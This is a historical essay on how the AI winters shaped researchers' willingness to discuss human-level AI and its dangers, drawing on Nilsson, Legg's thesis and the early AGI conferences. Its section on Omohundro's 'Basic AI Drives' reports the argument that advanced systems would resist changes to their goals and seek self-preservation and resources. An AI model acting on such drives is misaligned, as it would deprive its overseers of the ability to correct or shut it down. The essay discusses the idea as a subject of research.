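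The change at DARPA came when the mathematician Jack Schwartz became head of computing research in November 1987. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history based on interviews and agency documents, reports that the budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz ended the autonomous land vehicle project. Two of his program managers telephoned Raj Reddy, then president of AAAI, with what Reddy remembered as "a call for help". Their superiors wanted to know what the field had achieved, how to measure its progress and what breakthroughs it might produce in the next decade.

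AI also lost prominence more widely. In Google's collection of English-language texts, mentions of artificial intelligence dropped steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at their peak. No AI researcher received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010, although AI researchers had dominated its first ten years. These figures measure attention and prestige, which are poor guides to how many people worked in the field. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the United States, the 1991 model university curriculum included AI and robotics among the ten subject areas that every computer science student should study.

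McDermott's worst case was close to what happened, but the details differed. The autonomous vehicle did roll. FreakTakes, in an interview with roboticist Chuck Thorpe, recounts that DARPA ended the main contractor's role after a successful demonstration in 1987. Schwartz then increased funding for a related vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon. Some AI companies survived, and a 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use. Money for AI didn't disappear either, and DARPA's managers restored much of the funding for basic AI research for 1991 after one of them, Robert Simpson, argued for it at every opportunity.

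The prediction about names was partly right, and some of the renaming began before the bust. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from a large company said his group of four was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". He called this "expectation management", and Schank encouraged him. The National Research Council found that some users later made a similar change because "expert" implied too much ability. In 1989 DARPA's staff drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that moved "machine intelligence" under the heading "software", but the agency never released it.

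Not all of the new names were disguises. "Knowledge-based systems" seems simply to have been a more accurate description. Haigh explains that researchers on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, used labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" because the field had defined AI around symbols and rules, which excluded their work. Researchers also avoided the name "AI" in the 2000s, but the renaming of the 1980s is only weak evidence that researchers were hiding an interest in human-level machines.

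### From expert systems to superintelligence

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow expert systems and had little to do with human-level AI. He finds some of the grander language in the 1982 *Fortune* article, which began by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. If he is right, the bust discredited a product that few people had presented as a step towards superintelligence, and it is not obvious why that should have stopped researchers from discussing superintelligence.

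They could even have drawn the opposite lesson. In 1983 Schank complained that the field was applying old techniques to new subjects and insisted that a program that did not learn was "no AI program at all". When expert systems proved brittle, someone who agreed with him could have said that the systems failed because they lacked general intelligence, and that researchers should return to the original goal.

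Some promises made in the 1980s were broader than Muehlhauser's summary suggests. The encyclopedia entry *Strategic Computing Initiative* quotes Roland and Shiman, who wrote that the program's planners envisaged a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". A review in the New York Review of Books quoted the jacket of a book about the Fifth Generation, which promised machines that could "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments". Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1983, aimed to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. These people were promising something closer to human-level AI, and their failure to deliver it could have embarrassed anyone who talked about the same goal. Lenat kept working on Cyc, however, and the project continued at a private company from 1994.

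The best reply to Muehlhauser's point is that outsiders did not distinguish between kinds of AI. Schank predicted in 1983 that if businesses came to regard AI as a failure, ARPA would give in to the pressure and universities would stop wanting AI researchers. Waldrop found that most members of the public at his seminar did not distinguish AI from computers in general. Chandrasekaran expected AI to be blamed for the failures of people who were only writing programs in Lisp. If they were right, a researcher who had never sold an expert system could still suffer when expert systems failed, and would have had reason to avoid any claim that might remind funders of those systems.

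The funding record supports this only in part. Schwartz cut DARPA's basic AI program as well as its expert systems, but he raised the budget for speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and began funding research on neural networks and machine learning. Other agencies did not follow DARPA at first. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while spending by agencies outside the Defense Department rose from $26.5 million to $35 million.

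Schwartz's reasons also complicate the distinction between fear and disbelief. Roland and Shiman report that he considered AI possible in theory and promising, but nowhere near ripe. He thought computers were too slow and the basic concepts needed work. He compared the effort to trying to row to the moon, which could be reached, but not by rowing, however many oarsmen one used. He sincerely doubted the existing methods, but his doubt also gave researchers who disagreed with him and needed DARPA's money a practical reason not to propose ambitious projects in machine intelligence.

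That pressure applied mainly to expensive research. An essay on whether people could control a superintelligent machine didn't require a vehicle, special computers or a DARPA contract, so its author would have had more to fear from colleagues' ridicule than from Schwartz. Researchers could still publish even forecasts of human-level AI during the cuts. David Waltz, one of the few AI scientists known to have made such a forecast in these decades, published his in 1988.

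## Senior researchers on respectability, 1995 to 2009

By the mid-1990s the bust was over, but it had left AI smaller and more modest. AAAI membership had fallen since the late 1980s and levelled off at between 4,000 and 5,000 by 1996. Several senior researchers thought their colleagues had become too modest, and their complaints are the most direct testimony that concern for reputation changed what AI researchers worked on.

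The main source is Nils Nilsson. He finished his doctorate in 1958 and spent 23 years at SRI, a research institute in California, where he directed work on the general-purpose robot Shakey and helped develop PROSPECTOR, a specialised expert system for finding mineral deposits. He later chaired Stanford's computer science department and served as president of AAAI. Few people knew the field better, but he also had a stake in the argument, because he was trying to persuade more people to work on human-level AI.

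### Why researchers turned to specialised programs

In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), an article for AI Magazine, Nilsson wrote that the field had first aimed to build programs with people's general problem-solving abilities. Researchers had since shifted to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one limited area. He claimed that a shift back towards general competence was just beginning, and he expected the new programs to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

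Thirteen years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), the slides for a Stanford lecture, Nilsson listed fields where people were using AI methods, such as genomics, medicine and geology. He then wrote that little work was being done towards human-level AI and asked, "Why?" The slides don't answer directly, but his other writings from these years suggest several answers.

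One explanation for researchers' retreat from human-level AI is that the problem was too hard. Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit*, an abstract for a talk given about fifty years after the field began, compares human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The first slopes were easy, and the climbers predicted that they would soon reach the top. Then critics pointed to difficulties such as the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows too fast for any computer. Some climbers gave up on the summit around then. Nilsson's 2008 slides end with a chart, credited to his colleague Peter Hart, that makes a similar point as a joke. In the chart, AI began with a forty-year-old diagnostician and had reached a twenty-year-old hot-rod driver by 2005, but nobody knew when it would get to a ten-year-old child.

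Another reason Nilsson gives is that the specialised work was useful. In his mountain story, the climbers' improved equipment worked so well that many left for "green valleys", where they applied it to problems in biology, business and defence. Some also thought it nobler to help people lower down than to reach the top. Nilsson does not mention reputation in this account.

Sponsors also wanted useful results. In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Nilsson writes that during the winter many researchers turned to more modest goals and made "fewer brave predictions". Companies and government agencies looked to computing in general, rather than to AI, to solve their problems, and paid for better databases, user interfaces, computer networks and data mining. AI researchers became satisfied with adding "bits of intelligence here and there". This account links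 the bust to narrower goals through what sponsors would fund. A shortage of sponsors can stop an ambitious project even if nobody remembers a broken promise, so the account is only partial evidence that memory of the winter deterred researchers.

Some of the demand for results came from researchers themselves. In an AI Magazine article on what worked in AI and what didn't, Frederick Hayes-Roth (1997) said a field should be able to demonstrate incremental progress. He thought many researchers shared his values, as did many of the people who "patronize the field (in both senses)". In their statement, *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996), members of a panel at AAAI's 1996 conference similarly wanted problems that were ambitious but not too open-ended, and that researchers had a good chance of solving.

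Nilsson sat on that panel, but in the same year he posed an ambitious challenge. He asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building and do any task people might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs. It would have to learn jobs its programmers had not anticipated and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. So a senior researcher could still propose something close to general intelligence in the 1990s, at least if he described it as a concrete engineering test.

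He did something similar in a 2005 essay, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, whose title suggests that he expected some readers not to take the subject seriously. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, an article on paths to general intelligence, quotes his proposal for an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Researchers would instead measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The 2008 slides list some of these jobs, including roofer's helper, tour guide, and marriage and family counsellor. The test would have let researchers who aimed at human-level AI show the incremental progress that Hayes-Roth wanted.

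Other researchers thought human-level AI was the wrong goal. In his history, Nilsson reports that Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, argued that programs already outperformed people in many areas, that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that "there is no shortage of humans". Nilsson answered that employers would always want something cheaper than human workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. Hayes and Ford openly opposed the goal because they thought it was not worth pursuing, not because they feared for their reputations or believed it was impossible.

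### The respectability passage

In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, Nilsson says he thinks concern for respectability has had a "stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. He heard them say, for example, that critics used to attack AI for its "flossiness", or showiness, and that now the field had made solid progress, they should "not risk losing our respectability". According to Nilsson, one result of this conservatism was that researchers concentrated more on "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought, and less on "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence.

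Nilsson's account is better evidence than a historian's general impression because he was reporting what he had heard from colleagues. Their words also fit the definition of a deterrent fairly well. People who thought strong AI was hopeless would more naturally have objected that it would not work, but these researchers spoke of a risk to the respectability they had recently gained. Their use of "us" suggests they were worried about the whole field's reputation and not only their own, much as McDermott had been when he called for collective discipline in 1984.

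The passage is still second-hand. Nilsson names nobody, and "things like" indicates that he was giving the gist of several conversations. He says "some" researchers, which could mean a handful. His colleagues might have had technical doubts that he left out, since he disagreed with them and was trying to change their minds. Someone who doubts that strong AI is feasible and also worries about the field's reputation may mention only the worry, particularly to an enthusiast.

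The reported words include nothing about grants or a winter, and criticism of AI as showy was much older than the bust of the late 1980s. McDermott described the field as on the border of respectability in 1976. The passage is therefore evidence for a reputational deterrent, but it does not show that the winters created it. The passage would also make sense if AI researchers had felt insecure among other computer scientists throughout the field's history, and became more protective of their standing as it improved.

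Nilsson treated reputation as only part of the explanation. In the short section of his history on how AI scaled back its goals, he describes the same move from strong to weak AI and discusses what was achievable and what sponsors wanted, but not respectability. He never ranks the causes, so we can conclude that a well-placed observer thought reputation was one of them, but not that it mattered more than the difficulty of the problem.

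People who repeat Nilsson's passage have tended to make its claim stronger. Santilli, who reproduces it on a personal website, introduces it by saying that researchers in this century have been "very afraid" of even trying to build general intelligence because others might consider them cranks. In this introduction, Santilli attributes the fear to the AI winters and leaves out Nilsson's "some" and "I think", along with the other reasons Nilsson gave.

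Nilsson remembered the winter as fairly mild for researchers. In his history, he calls it a season "not of hibernation but of renewed efforts". In a 2015 interview reported in *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter* (Faggella, 2015), he said that AI researchers "weren't disheartened at all" and kept working. He was speaking decades later, and it isn't clear which downturn he meant, because the article dates the winter to the late 1970s and early 1980s, while his book dates it to the mid to late 1980s. Researchers could also have kept working hard while lowering their ambitions. But his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the winter left a whole generation of them frightened.

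### Minsky, McCarthy and Winston

Bostrom adds that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston echoed Nilsson's sentiment, but he only lists their names. They may have shared Nilsson's regret about the field's lack of ambition without sharing his explanation for it. The case for deterrence would be much stronger if all three had independently seen colleagues avoid human-level AI for the sake of respectability.

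McCarthy had expressed the regret long before the bust. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1971), a lecture draft from August of that year, he observed that much AI research had focused on programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, or on particular mechanisms, such as learning. He called this work worthwhile but said researchers must also attend to creating a general AI that could "tackle any problem doable by a human".

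AI researchers were already spending much of their effort on narrow programs when McCarthy was writing, before the Lighthill report and the usual date for the first winter. The winters may have made this imbalance worse, but they cannot have started it. McCarthy's explanation for the lack of general AI was also technical. He said the problem was far from solved, and he devoted the lecture to discussing it.

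Winston complained about exaggeration in 1982 and, according to Bostrom, later wanted the field to be bolder. These views are consistent, because researchers can pursue a difficult goal without promising to reach it soon. The caution that Winston and McDermott urged in the early 1980s therefore did not require anyone to give up on human-level AI, and researchers who did so to protect the field's respectability went further than the two had asked.

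All four men had an interest in the outcome. They had built their careers in an era of general ambitions, and by the 1990s many younger researchers were working on probability, statistics and practical applications. Senior scientists in other fields also complain that their successors lack boldness. But the four men had little to gain personally by the time they complained, and their seniority let them say what a junior researcher might not.

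There is some independent support for the founders' description of the field. Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, a technical report from Carnegie Mellon, surveyed leading AI textbooks and classified the works they cited. She found that 987 of 996 references (99%) were mainly about programming ideal mathematical behaviour into computers, although the most common expectation of AI was that it would build machines that behave like humans. Her categories do not match Nilsson's exactly, since a mathematically ideal program could be very general and a program that imitates people could be very narrow. The count also does not test the founders' explanation, because it does not measure motives. But it suggests they were right that the textbook version of AI had moved a long way from the public's idea of it.

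Senior researchers could still make grand statements about AI. Nilsson's history quotes a 2003 paper by Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, who called computational intelligence "the manifest destiny of computer science" and said that it must inspire generations of computer scientists to come. Feigenbaum had as much reason as anyone to be embarrassed by the expert-system bust, but he was famous enough to have little to lose. A doctoral student may not have had the same freedom.

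### The name of the field and the fear of another winter

Many popular histories say that AI researchers were afraid even to mention human-level AI. A typical example is *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019), a blog post that appears to copy an encyclopedia article. It says that by the 1990s researchers avoided any mention of "human level" AI for fear of being called "wild-eyed dreamer[s]".

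The phrase appears to come from a 2005 *New York Times* report by John Markoff, who made the narrower claim that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence". A programmer who called a speech recogniser "pattern recognition" to reassure a customer may never have had any interest in human-level machines. Avoiding an association with the founders' ambitions indicates that those ambitions were embarrassing, but it doesn't mean the programmer was suppressing a view about them. Markoff was also writing in retrospect about some people at the field's worst moment, so his report is weak evidence about what AI researchers were willing to discuss in 2005.

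In 2008, the computer scientist James Hendler published an article about how to avoid another AI winter, which is a better sign that the memory was still active in the 2000s. Hendler had managed research programs at DARPA and seen funding decisions from the inside. About twenty years after the bust, he still thought a repeat was plausible enough to warn his colleagues about.

*NLP Meets the World* summarises three conditions that Hendler blamed for the winter of the 1980s. The first was a cut in American government funding during the 1970s. He thought its effects took five to ten years to appear because projects already approved had to finish first. The second was that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry and moved to topics where they had made less progress. The third was that the hardware for running AI programs rapidly became cheaper and easier to own,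 which upset the established order among research groups.

The first of these conditions fits the record poorly, since federal spending on AI research more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. But the deterrence claim depends on the lesson Hendler's readers would have taken from him. As summarized here, his three conditions do not include excessive talk about human-level machines, although he does quote Lighthill's complaint that the field had not delivered what it promised. A reader who wanted to prevent another winter would have concluded that AI researchers should take more credit for their practical successes. That conclusion might have encouraged the concentration on useful programs that Nilsson disliked, but it was hardly a reason to keep quiet about the long term.

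Hendler and Nilsson also disagreed about what researchers had done wrong. Nilsson thought they had retreated to safe, useful work, while Hendler thought they had abandoned useful work too readily for harder problems. The two men may have been describing different periods, but their disagreement makes it risky to assume everyone in AI learned the same lesson from the winter.

### What they said about danger

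These researchers mostly regretted that their field had stopped trying to build human-level machines, not that it had failed to study the dangers. Their accounts therefore support the claim that wariness made researchers silent about human-level AI, but they give much weaker support to the claim that this silence led to the neglect of risk. If Nilsson's colleagues had followed his advice, they would have put more effort into building general machines. They might then have thought more about the risks, but the pioneers had pursued the same goal and mostly hadn't thought about them.

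Nilsson discussed superintelligence in the last chapter of his history. He quoted Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion and described the singularity, the predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes unimaginably fast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea and expected the singularity in 2045. Nilsson found some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" and reported that the whole idea had "provoked much derision", but he left readers to judge it. This is evidence from a well-informed insider that by 2009 the subject could hurt a researcher's reputation. However, people may have been mocking Kurzweil's confident dates rather than the possibility of dangerous machines. Nilsson did not connect the derision to the winters.

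He also quotes Jack Schwartz, who cut DARPA's AI budget in the late 1980s. Schwartz was the official AI researchers had most reason to fear, yet he was willing to write about superintelligence himself. In 1987 he wrote that if people could create artificial intelligences at all, the first successes might lead "swiftly" to superintelligences, which would create "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". He described the fear that dictators or small oligarchies could use robot armies and police to hold power without many people's cooperation, and that people with no reason to work might sink into pure hedonism. He was mainly concerned with misuse and social decay, and only partly with loss of control.

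Nilsson discussed the control problem by citing Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that advanced systems would have drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because both would help them achieve whatever goals they had. Omohundro thought it "absolutely critical" to build human values into such systems from the beginning. Nilsson called his concerns valid and did not describe the subject as disreputable or too speculative for AI researchers. But he cautioned that people would first have to agree on what human values are, which he expected to be hard because disagreements about values "often lead to wars". He then discussed the ethics of military robots and whether intelligent machines should have rights.

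Nilsson expected human-level AI, probably within the century. By 2009 he was retired and had already published his complaints about the field, so he is unlikely to have held back out of fear for his reputation or his grants. Yet he gave the control problem about a paragraph in a history of several hundred pages. He said he went no further because the problem looked very difficult and depended on a question about values that AI researchers could not settle by themselves.

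## The first artificial general intelligence conferences and Shane Legg's thesis

By the time Nilsson was urging his colleagues to be more ambitious, a small group of researchers had already taken up human-level AI under a new name, artificial general intelligence. Some of them also wrote about its dangers. Their careers are a test of the claim that memory of AI winters deterred such work, because if researchers were punished for discussing these subjects, this group's careers should have suffered.

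### A new name for the old goal

Shane Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur he had worked for, who wanted to compile a book on the old ambition of building thinking machines. A 2023 TIME profile of Legg dates the suggestion to 2002. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalled that AI programs at the time typically did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and that he wanted a name for systems that could learn to do many things. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but Legg and Goertzel did not know that.

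The label "artificial general intelligence" raised expectations, whereas some companies in the 1980s had dropped the label "AI" to lower them. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that AGI work differed from ordinary AI because it was "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Senior researchers had been warning against such short-term promises for more than twenty years. The editors also had an interest in promoting this work, since they were the chief architects of Novamente, one of the systems the book describes. Springer, a large academic publisher, issued the volume at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date.

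Goertzel and his colleague Bruce Klein had meanwhile organised a workshop in Washington, DC, on 20 and 21 May 2006, which about 40 researchers attended. Goertzel and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, opened the published proceedings with an overview of the new field, *Introduction* (Wang and Goertzel, 2006). Wang, Goertzel and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis then edited *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (Wang, Goertzel and Franklin, 2008), the papers from the first full AGI conference, which met in Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. Much of the volume looks like any other computer science proceedings, with papers on classification by neural networks and on non-deterministic semantics, but it also has a paper on governing lethal behaviour in robots.

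### What the organisers said about the past

The organisers talked openly about the field's history of failure. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the outline of a talk he gave in Shanghai, Wang (2007) listed earlier projects that had aimed at a thinking machine and remarked that "they all failed". He said that mainstream AI had turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s "partly due to the realized difficulty of the problem". This explanation concerns what researchers believed about the problem, though "partly" allows for other causes. In an online overview of the field, also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang wrote that human-level AI and similar topics had become "less taboo (though still far from popular)". The word "taboo" suggests he thought researchers had avoided the subject for social as well as technical reasons.

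Goertzel (2007) gave a similar mixture of reasons in a talk printed early that year. He complained of "distressingly little research", even among AGI researchers, on systems that could reflect on themselves and adapt creatively. He thought this was because such work was "just hard", harder than either narrow AI or the pure mathematics of general intelligence.

Goertzel also described the 2006 workshop as probably the first large-scale collision between academic AI researchers and "radical futurists". The academics and industrial researchers, whom he called fairly conservative, included Franklin and Sam Adams of IBM. The futurists included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with superintelligence risk. Goertzel was surprised by how little the two groups differed. He said many of the academics cared more about building general or even superhuman machines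 than they "commonly liked to admit" among their colleagues.

Goertzel's remark is one of the few statements from the 2000s that researchers privately held views they kept out of their academic work. He made it within a year of the event, about people he had just met. However, academics who travel to a workshop on general intelligence are likely to be more interested in it than their colleagues, so the remark is weak evidence about the rest of their departments. Goertzel was also building a movement and had reason to believe in hidden supporters. And he was describing interest in superhuman machines rather than worry about them.

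Goertzel thought mainstream AI research was opening up to the subject of human-level intelligence. He said the big AI conferences had held no workshops or special sessions on it five years earlier, but now they did, and AI Magazine had recently devoted an issue to it. He estimated that at least 50 people at a conference of 2,000 wanted to talk about it, which he regarded as progress.

### Legg's thesis

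Legg went further than most of the AGI group in connecting general intelligence with danger. According to TIME, he was working as a software engineer when he read a book by Ray Kurzweil and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learning machine. The University of Lugano accepted Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in June 2008. He described the title as "deliberately provocative".

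Most of the thesis is mathematics, and its central contribution is a formal measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took well-known definitions of human intelligence from experts, extracted what they had in common, and turned the result into an equation. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π therefore gets the score

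Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments have short descriptions and therefore count for more, so an agent cannot score well by mastering one complicated task while failing at easy ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and AIXI, which achieves the highest possible score, would need infinite computing power. But the definition let researchers treat superintelligence as a mathematical object and prove things about it. A referee could check the proofs without having any opinion on whether such a machine would ever exist.

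Legg (2008) kept his views on the future for the last chapter of *Machine Super Intelligence*. He first argued that the brain is a machine and very unlikely to be the best one possible. It runs on about 25 watts, whereas a large supercomputer of the time consumed 10 megawatts, and its nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, millions of times slower than the wires on a chip. He then described three ways people might build intelligent machines: scaling down theoretical models such as AIXI, simulating the brain, and artificial evolution. He claimed only that it was "not obvious that they will all fail".

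The discussion of risk takes up the final three pages. Legg expected that soon after the first convincing demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, somebody would build a larger and more powerful one, leading to Good's intelligence explosion. The result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He thought societies were slow to settle ethical questions, noting that people had debated racial and gender equality for centuries. He argued that researchers would have too little time if they waited until intelligent machines seemed close, so even a small probability justified starting work immediately. Chalmers made much the same argument two years later.

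Legg opened the same chapter by writing that superintelligent machines were "almost taboo" among researchers. He traced this to the optimism of the 1960s, the failures that followed, and cuts by disappointed funding agencies, after which other researchers "frowned upon" any talk of human-level machines. He added that academics generally avoided the whole subject and that one rarely came across its implications outside fiction. Legg, who was then working in the field, thus came close to making the full deterrence claim six years before Bostrom's book.

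Legg was a good witness to the 2000s but not to the winters. TIME gives his age as 49 in 2023, so he was about thirteen when DARPA started cutting its AI budget. He took his history of the winters from Crevier and a standard textbook. His account is evidence that a doctoral student in 2008 could read about the winters and find that this history explained his own experience, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is right.

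Legg also wrote that most researchers remained very sceptical that they would see truly intelligent machines in their lifetimes, and that they assured the public that the cleverest computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. He did not say that they privately thought otherwise. He reported that better algorithms and hardware had improved AI's reputation and funding, and that the ambition to build truly intelligent machines was returning as the mood improved. Researchers might have become bolder because they had less to fear, or because better results had given them more reason to believe such machines were possible.

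### Omohundro's paper on AI drives

Omohundro, whose concerns Nilsson called valid, presented the AGI movement's best-known risk paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), on the last day of the Memphis conference. He argued against the assumption that an AI system with harmless goals will itself be harmless. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system of any design will have unless its builders explicitly counteract it.

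Omohundro argued that a system that pursues goals has a reason to model and improve its own workings, because a better version of itself will achieve more. As it improves itself, it will be driven to state its goals precisely as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and will come to behave approximately like the rational agent of economic theory. He derived the tendencies that worried him from this. Almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, since a system with altered goals would stop pursuing its present ones. The drives towards self-preservation and resources that Nilsson cited follow in the same way, as does a drive to use resources efficiently. Omohundro allowed that some systems would want to change their own goals, and he ended by discussing how to design technology that would lead to a good future.

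This argument doesn't depend on a date for human-level AI or on a machine that hates people, which made it easier to defend than the forecasts of the 1960s. In a 2010 Singularity Institute paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues used it to distinguish their concern from the robot rebellions of science fiction. They described a danger that came from indifference, because a machine might have other uses for the resources people need to survive.

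The first conference on general machine intelligence included a paper by Omohundro on how such machines could be dangerous. The field's pioneers had talked just as openly about human-level AI but produced much less work on its risks. The paper's inclusion is some support for the idea that open discussion of human-level AI encourages work on its dangers, and that silence about it leads to their neglect. The support is limited because Omohundro had not needed the conference to think of the argument. He had spoken about self-improving AI at the Singularity Institute's own meeting in September 2007 and put a version of the paper on his website that November.

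The conference was also far outside mainstream AI research. One bibliography lists Omohundro's paper under a workshop on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AI, held alongside the technical sessions. An AI researcher who read only the AAAI proceedings could easily have missed it. Omohundro may have expected a mainstream conference to reject the paper, or he may have chosen an audience he knew would be interested. Without a rejection letter, his choice of venue is poor evidence of a penalty for such work.

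### What happened to the people who spoke

Ridicule is the easiest penalty to document. In 2006 the magazine *Skeptic* printed *A.I. Gone Awry*, an attack by the computer scientist Peter Kassan on the whole pursuit of human-level AI. Kassan called it "a degenerating research program" whose goal receded "like the mirage it is". Much of his article concerns missed deadlines, such as Douglas Lenat's promise that Cyc would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. He also quoted Bostrom, who had conceded in 2000 that the annals of AI were "littered with broken promises".

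Kassan also calculated that if every synapse in the human cortex needed one line of code, a program to simulate the cortex would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows. He put the chance of completing it at effectively zero. Legg considered the same problem two years later but thought that programmers needed only to reproduce the basic units and their connections, not write out each one by hand. His crude estimate was that this would require about ten times the computing power of the fastest supercomputer in 2008.

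Kassan's disbelief was clearly sincere. He attacked the feasibility of human-level AI and did not discuss its risks. An untenured researcher who read him might still have noticed how much scorn a public claim about human-level machines could attract. But newspapers across the country had reported respectfully on the announcement that prompted his article. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had said he was starting a company to build human-level AI on principles taken from the brain. Hawkins was rich and well regarded, so he could withstand a critical article in *Skeptic*.

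Legg's later recollections are also mainly of ridicule. The presenter of the 2025 podcast said that people had once considered AGI, in Legg's words, "the lunatic fringe". Legg told TIME that when he interviewed job applicants at DeepMind, he would bring up how soon AGI might arrive and the risks it could pose to see how they reacted, because many people found such ideas "completely bonkers". He also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, had thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecast of human-level AI. Both changed their minds in 2023, after rapid technical progress. By Legg's account, they had sincerely disbelieved the forecast rather than hidden their fears. But a student who agreed with the forecast would have had good reason to keep quiet after hearing that such people thought it crazy.

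Penalties in employment are much harder to find. After his doctorate, Legg became a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. He was open about his interests there. Upcoming's events listing for one of his public talks, *Machine Super Intelligence*, gives the last topic as "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, a fellow researcher, and the following year they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, where Legg went on to lead technical work on AGI safety. Hutter held a post at the Australian National University when the thesis appeared, and joined DeepMind in 2019. Wang was still at Temple when he and Goertzel wrote a later overview, *Introduction*. Franklin's university had hosted the first conference.

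Others worked outside universities. Omohundro gave his affiliation as Self-Aware Systems, in Palo Alto. Goertzel's later positions, as listed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), were at companies and at the Singularity Institute, by then renamed. They may have preferred to work outside universities, or no department may have wanted them. A department that quietly passes over a candidate leaves no public record, so the lack of known dismissals shows only that the penalties were not dramatic.

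Legg's thesis won a prize from a Canadian affiliate of the Singularity Institute, whose members already cared about the subject. His public funding is better evidence that the subject was tolerated. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the research with two grants, and Legg thanked it warmly because "many funding agencies are not willing to support such blue-sky research". His complaint was about speculative research in general, not superintelligence in particular.

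The group's publications show the same division. The academic journal *Minds and Machines* published Legg and Hutter's measure, and *New Scientist* covered their work. Legg described the chapter on risk as the only part of his thesis not based on earlier publications. He also noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. Yudkowsky did contribute to a 2008 Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, so respectable publishers were not closed to the subject. Editors seem to have most readily accepted work that treated superintelligence mathematically or as one of several possible disasters, although it is unclear how many papers of other kinds they received.

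These people were unrepresentative of AI researchers. Several had companies or could return to well-paid technical work, so they had little to fear from a hiring committee. They were also unusually convinced that human-level AI was coming. Someone who expects it by 2028 will put up with a good deal of mockery, whereas a researcher who gives it a 5% chance of arriving this century may drop the subject at the first sign of disapproval. If the deterrent worked, it worked mainly on the less convinced researchers, who don't appear in the proceedings.

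The witnesses also have a stake in how they describe the period. Founders of a movement gain credit for having been right when others ridiculed them, and Legg gave his interviews after his forecast had become respectable. His thesis is a better source because he wrote it before he could know how things would turn out, and he already used the word "taboo" in it. But he argued in the same pages that the taboo was weakening. He listed the speakers at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference, who included Rodney Brooks, director of MIT's AI laboratory, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. They could accept the invitation without agreeing with the organisers, but two of the most prominent people in AI were evidently willing to appear there publicly.

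## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 to 2009

In 2008, the year of the Memphis conference and Legg's thesis, AAAI asked a panel of leading researchers to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel's conclusions are the best record of what prominent academics jointly said about superintelligence in the 2000s. Most of the panel's members were mainstream researchers, the group the deterrence claim is about, unlike Legg and Goertzel, who had already committed themselves to building general intelligence.

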